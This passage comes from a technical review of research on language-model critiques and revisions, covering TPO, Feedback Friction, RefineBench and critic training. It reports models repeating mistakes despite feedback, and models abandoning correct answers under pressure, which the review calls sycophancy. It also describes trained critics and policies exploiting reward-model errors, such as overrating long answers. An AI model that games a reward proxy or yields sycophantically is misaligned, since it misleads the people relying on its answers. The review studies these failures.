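Each critique also needs control edits, which remove features of similar size that aren't in the critique. Without them, a drop in score might show only that the reward model gives damaged text lower scores. Removing a feature can have little effect if another feature makes up for it, so the test should also add each named feature to the rejected response. In the spaghetti example, the test would add the words "April Fools' Day" and check whether the score rises. A second model or a person would have to confirm that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. If a claim in a critique is false, such as the one about missing descriptions in the animation example, it fails without any edit.

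If editing the named features moved the score no more than editing the controls did, the critiques would contain no usable information about the reasons for the score, however sensible they sounded. Li and colleagues reported no such test, though it would take little compute. A test on 200 pairs, with three named features and three controls per pair and edits in both directions, would require 2,400 edits. At two model calls per edit, that is 4,800 calls, about as many as TPO makes on 250 queries in its default setting.

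## Does the model do what the critique says?

Models don't reliably follow critiques, although the strongest models of 2026 carry out precise corrections almost every time. A revision can fail because the critique was bad or because the model didn't follow a good one. TPO's results don't show which of these happened, since the policy model writes both the critique and the rewrite. To measure how well models follow good critiques, researchers have had to supply the critiques from outside the model.

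### Ten retries with an informed critic

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a solver model with a feedback model. When the solver got a question wrong, the feedback model received the correct answer, along with a worked solution if there was one, and wrote advice. A filter masked the correct answer wherever it appeared in the advice, so the solver couldn't copy it. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the advice in its prompt. In the paper's example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then two more, and the solver subtracts the two from 58. The feedback points out that it should subtract them from 35, and the second attempt is right.

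The solvers were three open Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks: two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16.

The Llama models received three grades of feedback. The lowest, binary feedback, was only a notice that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver wrote its own feedback with access to the correct answer, and for the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. With the highest grade, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points more than with binary feedback. (AIME has only 30 problems, so the first gain is eight problems.) Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points.

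These gains came from information that no scalar reward contains, so they are a poor guide to what TPO's critiques achieve.

Even so, accuracy levelled off, usually after two to four rounds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared the solvers' accuracy with the level they would reach if they acted on all the feedback they received. After ten retries, the best solvers were 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. On base-16 multiplication, no solver got above 20% accuracy.

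GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a wrong answer would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even with binary feedback. Llama-4-Maverick still missed about 14% of the questions with that feedback. On the MMLU tests, the researchers saw solvers repeatedly return to the same one or two options.

### Resistance, bad advice or difficulty?

For four of the tasks, the researchers used o4-mini to classify the problems that the two Claude solvers never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning a failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. Two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini's classifications 96% of the time.

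The highest percentages probably come from very few problems. The 85.7% for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA, for instance, could be six problems out of seven. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, bad feedback accounted for another 25–31% of the failures, even though the critic had the correct answer. In one example, a homeowner misses two insurance payments before her house burns down. Her best argument is that the policy didn't expressly make the insurer's duty depend on her payments, but the feedback kept steering the solver towards the opposite view. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) similarly reports that critics sometimes kept their own wrong view of a question after being shown the right answer. It tried to correct this by making the critic restate the correct answer before explaining anything.

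"Resistance" is also a broad label, covering both solvers that ignore good advice and solvers that try to follow it but can't do the mathematics. In a published example of resistance, Llama-4-Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback credits a particular cereal without naming it, and the solver repeats its answer. Feedback that has to withhold a fact can't help much when the solver doesn't know that fact.

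The researchers ruled out several explanations for models' resistance to critiques. Resistance wasn't noticeably greater on problems that needed more reasoning steps or on questions about more popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Different models got stuck on different questions. Presenting the history as a conversation instead of a single prompt made little difference.

Confidence did predict resistance. The researchers sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy

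$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the estimated probability of group $i$. If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is zero, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. At low entropy, feedback repaired almost none of the initial errors, while at high entropy it repaired 40–80% of them. However, the prompt already included the feedback. A solver that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading a correction has already failed to use it, so low entropy may be a symptom of resistance more than a cause.

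The solvers' own reports did not help predict failure. When asked, they responded more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and would update their view, but many then repeated the mistake.

One remedy, raising the sampling temperature a little each round, made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the attainable level. TPO also draws several rewrites per round, but it has no rule against repeating a mistake.

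### TPO with a small policy model

When Li and colleagues ran TPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, the average reward of the model's new answers fell over successive rounds. Copying the chosen response unchanged would have raised that average, so the rewriting made good drafts worse, at least as the reward model scored them. Li and colleagues conclude that TPO needs a policy model with basic skill at following instructions.

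That is plausible, but the experiment can't show which step went wrong. In *RefineBench*, where written feedback identified the grading criteria an answer had missed, the same 8-billion-parameter model raised its pass rate from 1.4% to only 30.1% in five attempts, less than half the 70-billion-parameter version's rate. So the smaller model does seem to revise less well, even when the critique is good.

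A second test points the other way. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to meet requirements such as an exact word count, and a program listed every remaining violation after each draft. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually met all the requirements in 75.8% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. So the small model can follow an exact instruction, such as one to cut twelve words. TPO's revision instructions are much less specific, and a model that follows them has to choose what to add, get the facts right and keep what was already good.

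TPO therefore probably requires more than the ability to follow instructions. An easy way to find out where the small model fails would be to have the larger model write the critiques and instructions while the small one rewrites the answers, and then swap the roles. If the reward rises when the small model only rewrites, its critiques were the problem.

### Has resistance shrunk in newer models?

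The best models now almost always follow a critique when it asks for precise, checkable corrections. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave 19 models up to eight revisions on each of 1,440 writing tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus succeeded in 69.0%, and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4%.

Better first drafts don't fully explain these gaps. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama met the length requirements in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 in 15.8%. Larger models weren't reliably better either. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback asked for anything from ten words fewer to 20 more.

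Depending on the type of task, 79–90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt often stopped the repetition, but it raised final success by only 10.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five for another small model. TPO's critique prompt already leaves out earlier critiques, so TPO is unlikely to gain much from this remedy.

It is harder to revise an answer to satisfy a reader than to hit a word count. *RefineBench* tested 34 models on 1,000 problems. The problems came from fields ranging from law to statistics, and each had a checklist of about ten criteria. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

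| Model | First attempt | Fifth attempt, no guidance | Fifth attempt, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

When the feedback covered only half of the criteria, the models corrected those points but still struggled with the rest. The guided scores may be somewhat inflated, because many checklists came from reference answers, and an item about the final result of a calculation could nearly reveal that result.

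The models of 2025 still had trouble with harder reasoning problems. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models left many mathematics, programming and puzzle problems unsolved after several turns with a teacher.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines revisions by more recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% addressed none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs that was supposed to decline other topics, but it answered when a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback said it should have declined. In every revision, GPT-5.2 kept arguing the point and changed only which painting job it recommended. Given the same kind of feedback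 on the same task, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt.

On programming problems, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback also failed, because the model broke a requirement that the previous version had met. This happened most on tasks with many requirements. A TPO rewrite that adds three suggested sections to an answer could fail in the same way.

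The most important result for textual rewards is that critiques helped much more when the critic had seen the grading criteria. On tasks that require specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues measured what share of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in a later one. Independent new attempts met 36.5% of them, and attempts guided by a critic that hadn't seen the criteria met 36.8%. When the critic had seen the criteria, the figure was 73.8%. TPO's critic has to infer the criteria from two answers, so it is closer to the critic that hadn't seen them.

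None of these tests repeats the *Feedback Friction* tasks, so they can't measure how much a given kind of resistance to feedback has fallen. They do suggest that a lack of good critiques now often limits the strongest models more than a failure to follow them does. Both problems remain on loosely defined tasks.

### When following the critique does harm

A model that does whatever a critique says will also follow a wrong one. *Feedback Friction* couldn't detect this, because its solvers retried only the questions they had got wrong. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers is correct, and that revision repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $s$ of the correct ones. Accuracy then changes by

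$$(1-p)\,r - p\,s.$$

If 90% of a model's first answers are correct, spoiling just over 2% of them cancels out the benefit of repairing 20% of the wrong ones. The more accurate the first answers are, the smaller the share of correct ones that revision can spoil before it does more harm than good. This may explain why gpt-oss 20B had a net loss of five MATH-500 problems under TPO. Even if revision had repaired half of its 20 wrong answers, spoiling 15 of the 480 correct ones would have produced that result.

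Models can make their answers worse when they revise without outside critique. When DeepSeek-R1 did this in *RefineBench*, 19.1% of the graded points went from correct to incorrect between the second and third attempts, and only 8.1% went from incorrect to correct.

The wording of a critique matters too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measured how often feedback turned correct answers about cause and effect into wrong ones. Models abandoned correct answers because the feedback said the earlier answer was wrong, not because of the critique's content. Without that statement, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer. However, the researchers tested only 20 correct answers per model, and even if the true rate were 14%, a sample that small would show no failures about one time in 20. When the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, stronger models were more likely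 to abandon correct answers.

Asking a model to check its work can lead it to correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. In an example from *ReCrit* (2026), a user asks a model to verify its answer to a chemistry question without saying what is wrong, and the model finds and corrects its mistake. *ReCrit* treats giving up a correct answer under the same pressure as a separate failure, sycophancy, because a simple count of changed answers would not distinguish it from a correction.

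Even the balance between repairs and damage can be hard to measure. *RAudit* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to judge the same responses to 1,000 questions about causal reasoning, and switching judges could reverse whether critiques appeared to help. Some responses included an admission that the previous reasoning was flawed but then returned to the original answer. A judge that relies on such admissions could easily count these responses as repairs.

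TPO has some protection against this kind of harm. Its critique prompt labels the best answer "chosen" and never labels it wrong, so it lacks the cue that caused the harm in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*. The cache also protects a correct answer, but only if the reward model gives a spoiled rewrite a lower score. The green-screen example shows the limits of both protections, since the policy model there followed a critique that praised a fault.

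## Can training make critiques and revisions better?

Training improves critiques and revisions on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. There is much less evidence for tasks such as giving advice or writing essays, where the reward is an estimate of what people like. TPO trains none of its models. A developer could instead train the critic to write more useful critiques, train the reviser to act on them, or train the policy model on its own revised answers so that its first attempt is as good as a revision.

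### Rewarding a critic for the revisions it causes

A developer can train a critic by scoring the revisions that follow its critiques, without defining what a good critique looks like. *RL4F* (2023) did this with GPT-3 as the fixed answering model and a separate model as the critic. The critic learned first from example critiques, then through reinforcement learning with rewards based on GPT-3's results on the task.

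Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to programming. Given a problem $x$ and a first attempt $y'$, the critic $Q_\theta$ writes a critique $c$, and a fixed generator $\pi$ writes a revised program $y$. Training adjusts only the critic's weights $\theta$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)}\big[R(y)\big],$$

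where $R(y)$ is 1 if the program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise.

An untrained critic rarely writes anything that leads to a working program, so training on this reward alone would start slowly. In a first stage, a model therefore wrote critiques with the test results in front of it, and the critic learned to write similar ones without seeing the results. The second stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The critic wrote a group of critiques of one program, the generator revised the program once for each, and critique $i$ received the training signal

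$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one critique in a group of eight leads to a working program, its signal is about 2.6 and the other seven each get −0.4. If all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from.

The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, and training used 18,820 competition problems. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, the generator solved 7.9% on the first attempt. One revision raised this to 8.4% with the untrained critic, 10.7% with GPT-4o as critic and 11.8% with the trained critic. After five revisions, the figures were 9.2%, 12.5% and 16.2%, respectively.

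Part of the improvement came from breaking fewer working programs. One revision guided by the untrained critic repaired the program for 2.3% of the problems and broke a working one for 1.8%, while the trained critic's figures were 4.7% and 0.9%. A critic given only the first stage of training also reached 8.4%, so learning from good examples wasn't enough. The fully trained critic, without the test results, did exactly as well as the untrained critic did with them, so training made up for the lack of outside information on these problems.

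Training the critic didn't help on every benchmark. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, five revisions under the trained critic raised its CodeContests score from 20.6% to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent problems, GPT-4o scored 34.1% with the trained critic and 35.5% with the untrained one.

### Why revision success is not enough

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics rewarded only for the outcome of the revision become bad at judging whether the original answer was right. They trained small critics on grade-school mathematics with three versions of the reward. Two of these, the correctness of the revision and the change in correctness, made the critic too cautious. It kept the solver from making correct answers wrong but did little to help it fix wrong ones. We would expect similar results from these two rewards, because they differ only by the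 first answer's score, which the critique can't change.

The third version paid 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This made the critic too aggressive, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that the critic thinks a first answer is correct with probability $q$, and that advising a change would repair a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoil a correct one with probability $s$. Compared with leaving the answer alone, the advice changes the expected reward by

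$$(1-q)\,r - 0.2\,q\,s.$$

Spoiling five correct answers therefore costs the critic no more than it earns by repairing one.

To address this, Xi and colleagues trained judgement first. In stage one, they rewarded the critic only for judging the first answer correctly. In stage two, they added a reward for correct revisions, kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalized the critic for moving far from its stage-one version. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of about 9% on the kinds of task used in training and 6% on others. *RefCritic* (2025) supports this order. Adding a reward for successful revisions improved the revisions, and training on verdicts beforehand was an efficient way to get a better critic.

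In TPO, the reward model picks the best answer, so the critic doesn't have to. But the critic still has to judge whether that answer needs changing, which is a similar problem.

### Training the reviser

Training can also teach a model to use critiques better. *ReCrit* sorts each pair of first and revised answers by whether each was correct, and gives each of the four outcomes its own reward: repairing a wrong answer, keeping a correct one, spoiling a correct one, and failing to repair a wrong one. Training changes only how the model responds after feedback, so that learning to revise stays separate from learning to answer.

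*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a reviser on writing research proposals, a task with no answer key. A judging model checks each proposal against nine criteria, one at a time. For each failed criterion, it returns the passage at fault, a description of the problem and a specific edit. These comments are far more precise than TPO's revision instructions, and each one corresponds to a known part of the score.

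The policy model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, drafts a proposal, reads the comments and revises. The reward for the whole sequence is the sum of the rewards for the draft and the revisions. If a proposal meets $P$ of the five primary criteria (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and $S$ of the four secondary ones (layout, writing, innovation and length), its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4,\\ P + S & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

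The formula is meant to put scientific quality ahead of presentation, but as printed it can do the reverse. A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7, which is more than the 5 a perfect proposal gets.

On 96 test questions, scored by a different model from the training judge, the trained model's drafts met an average of 3.1 of eight criteria, and its revisions after feedback met 4.8. (These totals leave out layout, which almost every proposal got right.) The untrained Qwen3-4B went from 2.5 to 4.3 with the same kind of feedback. Feedback added 1.7 criteria for the trained model and 1.9 for the untrained one, so training improved the first drafts, but there's no sign that it made the model better at revising. Without feedback, neither version improved its draft.

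The trained model also benefited less from comments in an unfamiliar style. Its revisions met 5.8 of the nine criteria with comments from the judge used in training and 6.0 with comments from the larger DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 5.1 with comments from Gemini 3 Flash. The paper suggests that the model had learned to interpret feedback written in the style of one model family.

### Learning from revised answers

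If a critique leads to a better answer, the policy model can learn to give that answer on its first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both the first attempt and the revision doesn't achieve this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* reports that it improved the revised answer but hardly changed the first, which is the only one a user sees when no critic is available.

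One of the paper's solutions, self-distillation, uses the revised answer $y_1$ as a training example for the original query $x_0$, as if the model had written it without any help. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\big],$$

where $A(y_1)$ is the revised answer's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Subtracting the average of the revised answers, as GRPO normally would, wastes good critiques. If revisions succeed 95% of the time, all eight in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time, and the signal is then zero. If only 30% of first attempts are correct, the paper's version still gives each correct revision a signal of 0.7.

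*Critique-GRPO* mixes first attempts and revisions in the same training group. For each mathematics problem, the policy model writes several solutions. If all are wrong, a critic comments on each one and the policy model revises its solutions. Training then rewards correct solutions from either stage. It gives extra weight to words in successful revisions that the model was unlikely to write.

The quality of the critique made a large difference on problems that a 7-billion-parameter model still failed after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the critique said only that the solution was wrong, the model corrected its solutions to 7% of these problems. Adding the correct answer didn't help, but step-by-step critiques raised the share to 55%. Critique quality had a smaller effect on the model's accuracy after training. Across eight benchmarks, accuracy averaged 42.7% with the better of two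 training methods that used scores alone, 44.6% with critiques that gave only a verdict, and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o.

In an ablation, the researchers added the method's parts one by one. Critique-guided revisions added only 0.6 points, choosing the better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. The last two gains depend on having revisions to learn from, so the revisions are worth more than 0.6 points, but most of the gain came from how training used them. The larger critic may not have been essential. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it learned from its own critiques, compared with 68.3% in the main version and 64.5% for the better score-only method.

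### Learning from feedback on each step

Zhang and colleagues train the critic together with the policy model in STRIDE. The critic comments on every step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the final answer, but it is rewarded only for a correct verdict. Even so, the share of errors it located correctly rose from 8% to 68% over training, as judged by GPT-5.

When the policy model fails a problem and the critic correctly judges the solution wrong, STRIDE finds the first step that the critic marked as wrong. If that is step four, the policy model makes separate new attempts starting from steps one, two, three and four. The prompt for the attempt from step four includes the critique, while the prompts for the earlier steps contain only an instruction to continue from there. Starting further back helps if the critic marked the wrong step, or if an earlier step was correct but did not lead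 towards a solution. The reward depends only on whether the new final answer is right.

With Qwen2.5-7B, STRIDE solved 84.6% of MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for GRPO and 81.4% for TANGO, a method that also trains a critic but converts its comments into a score for each step. Across five mathematics benchmarks, STRIDE averaged 51.1%, GRPO 37.0% and TANGO 46.1%. The averages were closer with Llama-3.1-8B, at 36.0% for STRIDE, 32.3% for GRPO and 33.5% for TANGO. Restarting only at the faulty step, without a comment, gave 74.8% on MATH-500, barely better than GRPO. Adding the comment raised this to 78.5%.

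### A critic that predicts the future in words

A conversation or a web search takes many actions, and the final reward gives little indication of which ones mattered. The standard remedy is a critic that predicts the total future reward after each action. It learns by comparing each prediction with the reward at the next step plus its prediction from there. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a critic in the same way, but its predictions are written as text.

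One language model plays every role, using different prompts. After an action, it writes a short prediction of what will happen and whether the task will succeed. It then sees what actually happened at the next step, writes a new prediction from that point, and merges the two into one description with more emphasis on the nearer event. Training moves the original prediction towards the merged one. To improve its behaviour, the model uses its prediction to criticise an action $a$ taken in situation $s$, writes a revised action $a^r$, and trains on the loss

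$$-\log \pi(a^r \mid s),$$

which makes it more likely to take the better action without the critique.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method completed 42% of simulated retail customer-service tasks, compared with 32% for GRPO and 31% for PPO, an older algorithm with a numerical critic. It also won 26.0% of games of Twenty Questions, compared with 18.4% for GRPO and 17.2% for PPO. The customer-service gains were smaller with the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, which completed 56% of tasks with the method, 49% with GRPO and 52% with PPO. The method had no consistent advantage in mathematics, where the whole solution counts as one action. PPO did slightly better with QwQ, and a simpler method that showed the model several of its own attempts did slightly better with Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics result is the closer parallel to TPO, which also revises one complete answer.

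Hong and colleagues also measured how well the critic predicted outcomes, using another model to convert each critique into a probability of success. On 100 retail conversations, these probabilities explained 33% of the variation in results, up from 18% before training. A numerical critic trained on the same conversations explained 41%. Since the written critic predicted outcomes less accurately, its advantage must lie in helping the model find a better action. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 29% of the retail tasks when the written critic was used to choose among several sampled actions without revising any of them.

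### One reward model with two outputs

In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid TPO's need to guess why an answer scored well. Their reward model reads an agent's whole attempt at a task, without access to the correct answer, and writes an analysis, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1. They trained it first on judgements written by a larger model, then with reinforcement learning. The critique and score come from the same analysis, but the critique may still not give the real reasons for the score.

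The agent, called Reagent, starts from Qwen3-8B and can search the web, run code and read files. In the text-only version, it reads the critique and tries again with no training. The score-only version uses reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + \lambda R_{\text{model}},$$

where $R_{\text{rule}}$ checks the final answer, $R_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's score, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The combined version uses the same reward but trains on first attempts and critique-guided revisions together. It gets no critique when it answers test questions.

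The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GAIA and WebWalkerQA require web searches and other tools.

| Version | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 21.4 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 90.4 |
| Text only, no training | 25.2 | 35.5 | 56.7 | 93.8 |
| Training without the reward model | 34.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 90.8 |
| Training with the score only | 36.9 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 92.2 |
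| Training with critique and score | 43.7 | 46.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 |

Unlike the other versions, the text-only version was not trained, so it can fairly be compared only with the untrained model, which it beat on every benchmark. Its low GAIA result therefore doesn't show that critiques are less useful than scores. In mathematics, one critique at test time improved results more than reinforcement learning with the score did.

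Adding critiques to training raised the GAIA result by 6.8 points, more than twice the gain from the score, but raised the WebWalkerQA result by only 0.9 points. The combined version also generated a second attempt for every first one during training. Fan and colleagues didn't test second attempts without a critique, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempts.

### What happens to the reward's errors?

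Training a critic against a reward model would remove one of TPO's main limits. A TPO critique can draw on only a few bits of information from the reward model, but a critic trained on thousands of scored revisions could learn in detail what the model scores highly, even something unusual such as bluntness. It would learn the reward model's errors just as readily. If FsfairX overrates long answers, advice to add another section will often raise the score, and training will make that advice more common. Unlike TPO, a trained critic would also apply any trick that raised the score on one query to later queries.

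Some evidence suggests that such errors do get through. In the Gemma experiment described earlier, training a model on its own judgements increased the number of answers the judge accepted but not the number that were correct. When Zhang and colleagues added the critic's step-by-step scores to STRIDE's reward, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.6% to 82.6%. Reagent's results improved as $\lambda$ rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, then dipped slightly at 0.5. EvoIdeator's revisions met the length limits only 18% of the time, half as often as its drafts, although the untrained models also broke the limits more often after revising. With Xie and colleagues' trained critic, more LiveCodeBench programs passed, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

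Other results suggest that an imperfect critic can be harmless or even useful. TANGO's step scores raised MATH-500 accuracy well above GRPO's, and Reagent's score helped on nearly every benchmark. Even with an untrained critic, STRIDE did slightly better than GRPO (75.2% against 74.6%). Zhang and colleagues explain that if a bad critique makes every new attempt fail, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. They call this a guarantee against harm, but that goes too far, because training would still reward a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

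That protection also depends on an answer key. If a preference model scored the new attempts, a bad critique could lead to an answer that the preference model overrates, and the policy model would learn from it. Almost all the methods described here had unit tests, correct answers or a simulated task to keep the reward accurate. *EvoIdeator* is closest to TPO's situation, because a judging model supplied both the comments and the reward. A second judge confirmed most of the improvement, but no people rated the proposals.
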